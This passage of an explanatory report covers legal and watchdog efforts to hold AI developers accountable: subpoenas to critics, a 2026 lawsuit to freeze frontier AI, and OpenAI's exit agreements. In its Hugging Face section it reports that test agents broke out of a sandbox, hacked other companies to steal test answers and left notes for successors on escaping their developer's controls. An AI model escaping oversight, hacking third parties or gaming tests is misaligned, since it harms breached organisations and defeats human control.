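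Nobody outside Bonta's office can tell whether the group's complaints influenced him. The Hugging Face attack brought the February dispute back to public attention, and in July Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The attack involved later, experimental models, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous or that OpenAI misread its own framework. But it was the kind of event those safeguards are supposed to prevent, and OpenAI had acknowledged in February that its monitoring was not yet good enough to prevent harm.

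### The subpoenas of 2025

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In an American civil case, each side's lawyers can usually send one to someone outside the case without asking the judge first. The recipient then has to comply, negotiate or object, and will normally need a lawyer for any of these.

OpenAI's subpoenas came out of its litigation with Elon Musk, who co-founded the company, left in 2018 and later sued it for abandoning its original mission. OpenAI suspected that Musk or other competitors were supporting some of the groups that opposed its restructuring. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to an NBC News count cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*.

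OpenAI asked for more than funding information. Johnston said it wanted every text message and document the Midas Project had about the restructuring. It also asked which former employees, congressional offices and potential investors the group had spoken to, and what it had told the former employees. OpenAI wanted Calvin's communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI staff, along with information about Encode's backers and any contact with Musk. A sheriff's officer delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home.

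Calvin called this intimidation and said the Musk lawsuit was a pretext. Encode, which had only three staff according to Fortune (2025), was supporting SB 53 and criticising the restructuring. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to find out whom it needed to win over, or to overwhelm his group with paperwork while the attorneys general were deciding. He said that if the company had asked, he would gladly have told it that Musk did not fund him.

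Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode because Encode had sided with Musk in the litigation and OpenAI wanted to know whether it had conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He said the company was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that using a sheriff's officer to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only sent comments on how to harmonise the bill with other standards.

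This explanation fits some of the demands better than others. A company in litigation with Musk has an obvious reason to ask whether he is paying the people who support his side, and Encode had chosen to take a position on the case. It is much harder to see how Calvin's conversations with lawmakers about an AI safety bill, or the names of the former employees the Midas Project had talked to, could bear on Musk's claims. These demands don't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, because lawyers routinely ask for more than they need and expect to bargain. But an excessive request is much harder on a three-person nonprofit than on a large company with its own legal department.

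Some of the criticism came from people who knew OpenAI well. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great", and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He thought Musk really was out to get OpenAI, but warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, criticised what she called the company's dishonesty and intimidation in policy work.

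No court appears to have ruled publicly on whether OpenAI's demands to these groups were proper. The accusation of intimidation therefore rests on the demands themselves, their timing and the two sides' accounts.

A few weeks after the dispute became public, Johnston said that insurance brokers were refusing to cover The Midas Project because of the news coverage. Insurance is important to a watchdog because it can pay for lawyers if a company sues over something the group has published. Johnston remarked that making an organisation uninsurable would be one way to constrain its speech. He offered no evidence that OpenAI had intended this, though the effect on the group is the same either way.

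The subpoena may also have discouraged insiders from talking to the group. An engineer like the one at Larkfield might hesitate to give a watchdog her memo if she knew the company could later demand the group's messages with former employees. Journalists often have legal protection for their sources, but a campaign group cannot rely on the same protection.

### Little money, no access and partial legal protection

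Most states have laws against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which aim to silence critics. Under California's version, someone sued for speaking about a public issue can ask the court to dismiss the claim early. The claimant must then show a probability of winning, and a critic who gets the claim dismissed can recover legal costs. This law would help the Midas Project if OpenAI sued it for defamation over the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. The group quoted the company's own documents and reached a conclusion that several outsiders shared, so OpenAI would struggle to show that it was likely to win.

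A subpoena does not trigger this protection because it is not a claim against the recipient. Other rules help a little. A federal judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the First Amendment can protect a campaign's internal messages from disclosure. But the recipient usually has to raise these objections, and a group that once ran for months on less than $25,000 could spend that much on one dispute over documents.

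The Midas Project depends on donors but accepts no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders, and it may refuse other gifts that could compromise its independence. This rule protects its credibility but excludes many of the richest people with an interest in AI. The group therefore relies on the remaining donors to keep giving, and it is easier to raise money with a vivid accusation against a famous company than with a finding that another company kept its promise.

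Watchdogs also have no right to inspect a model or visit a laboratory. Even Bonta, who can issue subpoenas, alleges that OpenAI gave him little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. On the day he sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to unreleased models and training data, and will publish two reports.

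That is far more access than the Midas Project has ever had, but the assessors have it because OpenAI agreed to it. The company can ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. A group that depends on a company's cooperation also has more to lose by accusing it of breaking the law than the Midas Project, which has no such access to protect.

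### Checking promises or grading companies

The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation came out of a wider effort by The Midas Project, whose website Watchtower records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The group takes a promise a company has made, waits for an event that should trigger it, and checks whether the company did what it promised. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* summarises some of the findings from 2025 and early 2026.

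In August 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company, promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. A later model scored 49%, just within the limit. Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google released a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model.

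The case against xAI is stronger than the one against Google because xAI exceeded a numerical limit it had set for itself. The case against Google relies on an inference about which model was running, which only Google can check.

The main weakness of the method is that companies can change their own commitments, as Anthropic did. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026 it also removed from that policy its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. A tracker can publicise such changes but cannot call them violations, because the company has withdrawn the commitment. Gallagher concludes that independent audits would not be enough either, and wants someone other than the companies to write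 the standards, as an independent board does for American accounting.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, avoids this problem by grading companies against its own standards. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the institute's staff used public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies to gather evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, ranging from current harms to plans for controlling superhuman AI. Eight outside experts then graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The experts gave a D to xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and a D− to Alibaba Cloud. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers control of superhuman AI.

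A company cannot improve its grade just by lowering its own targets, and a journalist or investor can quickly compare eight developers. But a C+ combines many judgements about what matters, and nobody can prove it wrong in the way that OpenAI could try to prove the Midas Project wrong about a sentence. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer may do better by publishing more documents. Getting a bad grade is not illegal, whereas an attorney general can act on a finding by Watchtower that a company broke a promise, if the promise is part of a framework that SB 53 covers.

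Critics object, with some justification, that these groups share a viewpoint and sometimes funders. Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, has been one of the Future of Life Institute's graders, and Encode's lawyer publicly supported the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework. Agreement within such a small circle is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, which may help explain why OpenAI looked into whether he was backing its critics.

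Kwon made the accusation directly in October 2025, writing that the Midas Project had "suddenly" appeared around the time that Musk sued OpenAI, which raised "transparency questions". Johnston answered that the group was 19 months old and had never taken money from Musk or spoken to him. That puts its founding in about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing. There was much less evidence for his suggestion that Musk was involved. Johnston had already written that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison", and Watchtower's finding against xAI is at least as damaging as its finding against OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's graders also rated xAI well below OpenAI.

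Questions about who funds the Midas Project predate its dispute with OpenAI. In an early online discussion, a reader complained that the group's website named no one involved, so for all he knew it belonged to a competitor of the company it was targeting. Johnston replied that he had announced the project under his own name and that a nonprofit must disclose its finances in annual public filings. Those filings show how much a charity raised and spent, but American law generally lets it withhold donors' names from the public version.

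## The 2026 lawsuit asking a court to halt frontier AI development

The Midas Project could only ask the attorney general to act. On 12 November 2026, four other nonprofits asked a California court to stop five of the largest AI developers from building anything more capable than their current models. The nonprofits rely on the companies' own warnings about AI and on incidents in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into other organisations' computers. The best known of these incidents is the attack on Hugging Face.

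### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an agent could carry out complicated cyberattacks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI left off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking. According to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general later sent the company, OpenAI had also failed to confirm that the test environment was cut off from the internet.

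The agent exploited a software flaw to get out and then spent several days breaking into Hugging Face. Along the way, it took over an access point on another company's network and found logins for four other online services. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The attorneys general wrote that the purpose was to steal the test answers. They described a single agent, but later accounts, including the nonprofits' complaint, put the number in the hundreds.

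Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took responsibility five days later and said it had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

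OpenAI has since called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and conceded that agents can take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened, but they will probably disagree about whether the attack broke any law and whether it justifies stopping work on models that have not yet harmed anyone.

### The attorneys general's letter

The attorneys general sent their letter to Sam Altman on 3 August. Besides Iowa, they represented Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania, Missouri, Indiana, Oklahoma, Kansas, Nebraska, South Carolina, Alabama, Arkansas, Utah, Idaho and Montana. All fifteen are Republicans, even though President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

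The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, but did not name any. Both kinds of statute fit the case awkwardly. Consumer-protection law mostly concerns how a company treats its customers, and OpenAI was not selling the unreleased model to anyone. The Pennsylvania Attorney General confused this point by saying in a press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, that OpenAI had "released" the model. Privacy statutes would matter more if the agent had obtained personal information, but the attorneys general did not allege that it had.

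They demanded that OpenAI preserve eleven categories of records, protect from retaliation any staff who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. The records included everything about the unreleased model, any complaints about safeguards, and notes that an agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls.

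The demand for records probably had the most legal force. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for destroying any. After this letter, OpenAI could hardly claim not to expect a lawsuit. The duty to keep evidence eases one of the problems that Cen and colleagues identified, that a developer may have changed or retired a model before anyone can examine it. But the demand to stop testing was not a court order, and OpenAI could lawfully refuse it. The attorneys general asked no questions and set no deadline for a reply. Florida, one of the signatories, went further in September when it requested an injunction.

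### How the Unfair Competition Law works

The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because the ban covers "unlawful" practices, a claimant can use it to enforce rules from almost any other law, usually even if that law gives private people no right to sue.

Suppose a health regulation required apps like Larkfield's to display a warning about dosage errors, and only state officials could enforce it. If Larkfield left the warning out, a customer who paid $20 for the app and would not have bought it with the warning could sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The court could order Larkfield to return her $20 and add the warning, but not to pay her hospital bill, because that law does not provide for damages.

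She also needs to have lost the $20 to sue. Until 2004 anybody could sue on behalf of the public, and some lawyers used this power to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The attorney general is exempt from this requirement.

The nonprofits are seeking an injunction and are not asking the developers to return any money. A judge rather than a jury decides claims under this act. That may hurt the nonprofits, since predictions of human extinction are more likely to sway a jury than a judge who has to assess them under a legal test.

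### The practices under attack

Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026, leads the case. His clients are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the foundation linked to OpenAI, and two companies in SpaceX's AI division. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful:

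- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The groups want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day of the complaint. The other would bar the companies from using AI to autonomously carry out or direct research into more capable AI.

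No California statute bans artificial general intelligence, so the groups have to rely on other legal grounds. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, lists three: the law against unauthorised computer access, public nuisance law, and the state's policy of promoting safe development of frontier AI.

The rule about computer access fits the Hugging Face attack best. But California's main computer access statute punishes people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission, and according to the attorneys general, OpenAI did not know about the attack until it was over. The nonprofits also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously, but that law does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew. It also concerns harm that the AI caused to the claimant, whereas the loss the nonprofits describe is the cost of responding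 to AI risks. The nonprofits might do better to argue that after July every developer knows what such tests can lead to, so a company that repeats them carelessly is acting knowingly.

Public nuisance covers more of what the nonprofits object to. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous to children. The ruling helps the nonprofits because it shows that a company can create a nuisance by promoting a product it knows is harmful. However, the lead was already on the walls when the case began, and the court ordered the companies to pay to clean it up.

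The policy of safe development is the weakest of the three because it is not a prohibition. Its obvious source, SB 53, does not forbid companies to build more capable models. The groups may have to argue that the companies' conduct is "unfair" rather than unlawful, since a judge deciding what is unfair can consider whether a practice conflicts with a policy the legislature has declared. The judge would then have more discretion, and the companies would have more grounds for appeal.

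### The companies' warnings as evidence

Besides the Hugging Face attack, the groups' opening examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. These incidents vary widely in seriousness. The news stories the groups cite for them are about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so on these examples the case against Google, Meta and SpaceX depends much more on predictions.

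Many of those predictions come from the companies themselves. The table lists some of the statements in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* and how a defence lawyer might reply.

| Company | Statement | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | He wrote it before OpenAI existed |
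| Anthropic | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25% | He was describing AI's whole future, not Anthropic's next model |
| Anthropic | It told investors in November 2026 that all insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | Companies list remote risks in such filings to avoid misleading investors |
| Google | A DeepMind paper described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" | The paper was about preventing them |
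| SpaceX | Elon Musk said AI had the potential for "civilization destruction" | He gave no probability |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg raised concerns about whether humanity would keep control of superintelligence | He did not say that it would lose control |

A court will normally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. These statements would make it very hard for any of the companies to claim that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. They also make it embarrassing to use the natural defence that the danger is too speculative for a court to consider, because the companies' lawyers would be contradicting their clients' chief executives. The lawyers can avoid this by arguing that the danger is real but the company's safeguards are adequate.

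A company can foresee a danger without breaking the law. In Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, Platkin calls it "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are unsafe "in any respect". This can't be right as a general rule. Every carmaker knows that people will die in its cars, but its liability depends on whether it took reasonable care or sold a defective car. Amodei's 25% is also much less useful to a judge than it sounds, because a judge deciding whether to stop Anthropic would need to know how much its next model adds to the danger, given what its competitors will build anyway.

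The groups also quote insiders such as David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official who warned in October that the risks were "much larger" than those of a nuclear power station melting down. He presumably knows more than an outsider about what OpenAI has done to prevent a disaster, so a court might learn more from his testimony than from a decade-old remark by Altman.

Sixteen people had asked a court for something similar three years earlier. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against OpenAI and Microsoft was mainly about privacy, but it also used the Unfair Competition Law. According to Courthouse News, the complaint quoted Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and asked the court to freeze OpenAI's development until an independent council could approve its products. The claimants appear to have withdrawn the case within a few months. The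 new complaint repeats the quotation but has much stronger evidence, because in 2023 no AI agent had yet attacked another company on its own.

Quoting executives' warnings in a complaint could discourage executives from talking about danger in public, much as fear of liability can discourage companies from recording it. That would leave watchdog groups and lawmakers less informed.

### Whether the nonprofits can sue

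In September, two months before the nonprofits sued, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about whether anyone could sue before an AI disaster happened. The first obstacle is Proposition 64, which requires the groups to show that they lost money or property.

The advocacy groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) gives this argument some support. In that case, a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals, and California's highest court held that this could count as lost money or property. The work had to serve the association's existing mission, and time spent preparing the lawsuit did not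 count.

Federal courts are stricter about who can sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose what a defendant does. This is a good reason for the nonprofits to stay in state court.

Even there, the ruling may help some of the four groups more than others. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risks, so the companies can argue that it would have spent the money on those risks anyway. The Irreplaceable Education Fund has a clearer loss because it says it moved resources away from other work. The case can go ahead even if only one of the four qualifies. But that group must also link its loss to each company's conduct, and money it spent because of the Hugging Face attack does little to show a loss caused by Meta.

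### Whether a court can stop something that has not happened

The Unfair Competition Law allows a court to restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the groups can sue before a disaster happens, whereas an ordinary negligence claim requires an injury. But judges who stop a nuisance in advance generally want strong evidence that it would otherwise happen. The groups can show that AI agents have already broken into computers, and a judge could reasonably expect this to happen again, but an engineered pandemic is much harder to predict.

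A judge who accepted the plaintiffs' evidence could still refuse to order the freeze, because an injunction is supposed to fit the wrong it corrects. If the proven wrong is that agents escape from tests, the judge could instead require better isolation, constant monitoring and outside inspection. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop one kind of test until the company could run it safely. That demand fits the Hugging Face attack far better than a ban on all more capable models at five companies.

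The nonprofits are also asking for more than SB 1047 would have allowed. That bill would have let the attorney general sue over a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the nonprofits want to stop all more capable models without a separate finding about each. The companies will probably argue that a judge should not impose a stricter rule than the one the governor vetoed. The nonprofits can answer that a veto does not make anything legal, and that SB 53 leaves other laws in place.

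A judge who granted the order would also have to supervise it, which would mean deciding which changes make a system "more capable". A new model might be better at mathematics than its predecessor but worse at programming, and a company can improve an old model by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem. The ban on autonomous research would be even harder to enforce, because somebody would have to decide when an AI system that helps an engineer has begun to direct the work.

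California courts can decline to take on this kind of supervision. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), nursing home residents sued under the Unfair Competition Law to enforce minimum staffing levels. The appeals court declined to intervene because it would have had to monitor staffing at each home, a task that belonged to the state's health department. The nonprofits can reply that no California agency has the power to stop a frontier developer from training a model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September, does not provide that power either, because it asks for outside safety checks but has no sanctions. A flat ban may also be easier to enforce than an order to take adequate precautions, if the judge can find a simple measure of capability.

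It is less clear how the ban would end. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants a freeze until the technology is "under control", but there is no accepted test for that. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October have a similar problem because, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

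### What the companies may argue

Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' case, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of 13 November, the day after the groups sued, no company had filed a response in court and no judge had ruled.

OpenAI may repeat its answer to Florida, that it has already paused training of its most capable models. Courts are generally wary of this defence because a company that stops voluntarily can start again once the case is over. OpenAI also said it wanted rules for the entire industry and "not just one company". That is a fair objection to Florida's lawsuit but a weaker one here, because the nonprofits have also sued most of OpenAI's main American rivals.

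Developers in other countries would remain free to continue. The companies can argue that a freeze would let Chinese laboratories catch up without making anyone safer, and a judge deciding whether to grant an injunction can consider how it would harm the public. The argument has some merit, though it assumes that foreign laboratories would advance as quickly without American models to learn from. The companies may also invoke the First Amendment, since federal appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech. This defence would be stronger against a ban on publishing research than against a ban on running agents that break into computers.

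### The lawsuit against slowing down

Some of the same companies also face a lawsuit for allegedly slowing AI development. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that the new antitrust suit accuses the four of coordinating to do this, potentially at the expense of people who pay for their services. Antitrust law bans certain agreements between competitors that restrict what they offer. A subscriber could argue that she pays the same monthly fee for a worse model than she would have had if the companies had kept competing.

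The nonprofits object to what each developer builds, while the antitrust claimants object to an alleged deal between the developers. Several chief executives have publicly supported slowing down, but that alone does not prove a deal. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that claimants must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just that competitors behaved alike. Each company may decide on its own to delay a model. The companies may also jointly ask Congress to slow them all down, because antitrust law generally protects lobbying.

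If there was an agreement, good intentions might not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, claiming that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right. It held that Congress had chosen competition, and that engineers who thought competition unsafe had to ask Congress to change the law. AI companies could try to distinguish a temporary pause for safety research from a pact about prices, but the case is similar enough to be a problem for them.

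The antitrust suit appears to have gone no further than the claimants' allegations. Even if the claimants won, the nonprofits could still win a court-ordered freeze, because a company that obeys a judge's order is not conspiring with its rivals. A settlement would be riskier, because if all five developers promised one another and the nonprofits to stop building more capable models, that would be much the same kind of agreement that the antitrust claimants say is illegal.

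## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Florida and the nonprofits both rely partly on public statements by former OpenAI employees. Until May 2024, many people who left OpenAI could not safely make such statements, because they had signed an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI had warned them that they could lose shares they had already earned if they did not sign.

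Two kinds of contract can silence an insider even when nobody has broken a law. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, but an engineer who signs one can still call her old employer reckless if she reveals none of it. A non-disparagement agreement forbids the criticism itself, even if it is true and based on public facts. Whistleblower statutes override both agreements for some reports, mostly those of illegal conduct. An engineer who only wants to warn that a company is testing its models too hastily may therefore still be bound by her contract.

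### What departing employees signed

Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the exit agreement on 17 May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her finding that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach.

Because of that secrecy, when several senior people resigned from OpenAI that month, outsiders could not tell whether former employees who said nothing had no complaints or had signed an exit agreement. People considering a job at OpenAI could not tell either.

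Piper's second article, which North County Cruisers reposted, describes how OpenAI got the signatures. OpenAI's employees received much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that "vested", or became theirs, in stages. Employees usually think of vested equity like salary already in the bank. But OpenAI told departing staff in a letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity.

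In two cases Piper reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another representative told a second person that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

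A court probably would not have enforced the agreement. American contract law generally requires each side to give something in exchange, and OpenAI was offering people only what they had already earned. OpenAI could have argued that the equity had always been conditional, since under the founding documents of the company that held it, departing employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign.

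Few people would risk millions of dollars to find out which side was right, especially with a week to find a lawyer. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they can't be enforced.

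### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which, according to Sayidali and colleagues, put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk.

OpenAI has since said it never took back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo had little way of knowing this when he refused to sign, because the company was telling departing employees that they could lose theirs, and those who had signed could not discuss the agreement.

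The law offered him little protection, and press coverage made OpenAI back down. The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman apologised and wrote that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Piper then reported that Altman had signed the founding documents in April 2023, and that Kwon had signed the letter telling departing employees to sign or lose their units.

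Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the threat, because a chief executive may sign such papers without reading every clause. But the threat was in the documents that governed everyone's equity, so it is hard to dismiss as a stray clause. By Kwon's own account, some people at OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks before Vox published its story.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed an exit agreement, and not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses. It also said it would remove those clauses from its standard exit papers. The exception was for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says that the release covered a majority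 of past employees.

Outsiders found the release hard to verify, because anyone OpenAI had not released was still forbidden to say so. The online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to get around this by listing former employees who said they were free to speak. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a notice that a company has received no secret surveillance order, which the company takes down if it receives one. The post noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release, but this was weak evidence that the others were still bound, since someone who is free to criticise a former employer may not want to.

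### Shares that employees cannot freely sell

OpenAI's promise in May protected people's ownership of their equity but gave them much less assurance that they could sell it. Because OpenAI was a private company, its employees could not sell their shares on the stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges a sale to chosen investors. In late 2024, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share in one such sale. Fortune (2024) reported that only people who had received their stock units more than two years earlier could take part, and that they had until 24 December to decide.

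An employer can put pressure on its staff by controlling who may sell their equity, even if it never cancels any. After one former employee refused to sign the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that people who did not sign would be excluded from future tender offers. He could have been left with equity worth millions on paper and no way to sell it. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else, and that it did not expect this to change.

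However, former employees could not always sell as much as current ones. A CNBC report republished by Newsio (2024) found that in at least two tender offers the limit was $2 million for former employees and $10 million for current ones. Former employees also typically had to wait months longer. Under those limits, a current employee with $6 million of vested equity could sell all of it in one offer, while a former employee with the same amount would need three offers and would have to stay eligible for each.

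Another clause allowed OpenAI to buy back people's equity at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Even at a fair price, the seller would lose out on any later growth. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in late 2024 and $852 billion in August 2026, so anyone forced to sell at the first valuation would have missed most of the gain.

In late May 2024, a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would ever exclude people from share sales or force them to sell, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2024) republished. After the report appeared in June, OpenAI said it would treat current and former employees alike in future sales, and it withdrew the buy-back clause.

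Current staff also had reasons to be careful. The founding documents allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said employees could also lose their vested equity under the agreements they signed on joining if the company fired them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. An employee who showed a regulator an internal test result might therefore have risked years of past pay as well as her job.

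The sums are also large at other laboratories. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. That equity would be worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year, and the engineer may not be able to sell it without the company's help. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the United States.

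A stock-market listing would weaken this hold, because employees could sell their shares to anyone once any initial restrictions ended. Wallstreetcn's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and completed another tender offer, worth about $7 billion, in August. Even after a listing, dismissed employees normally lose any unvested equity.

### The Right to Warn letter

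On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

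The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak duties to share what they know with governments. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, they argued, insiders are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop insiders from raising concerns with anyone except the company. The signatories considered whistleblower law inadequate because it focuses on illegal acts, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

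Florida's allegation that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o illustrates the gap. No American law at the time set a minimum length for such testing, so an employee who objected would have been in much the same position as Catherine Coward, the Georgia nurse.

The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
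2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as trade secrets were protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

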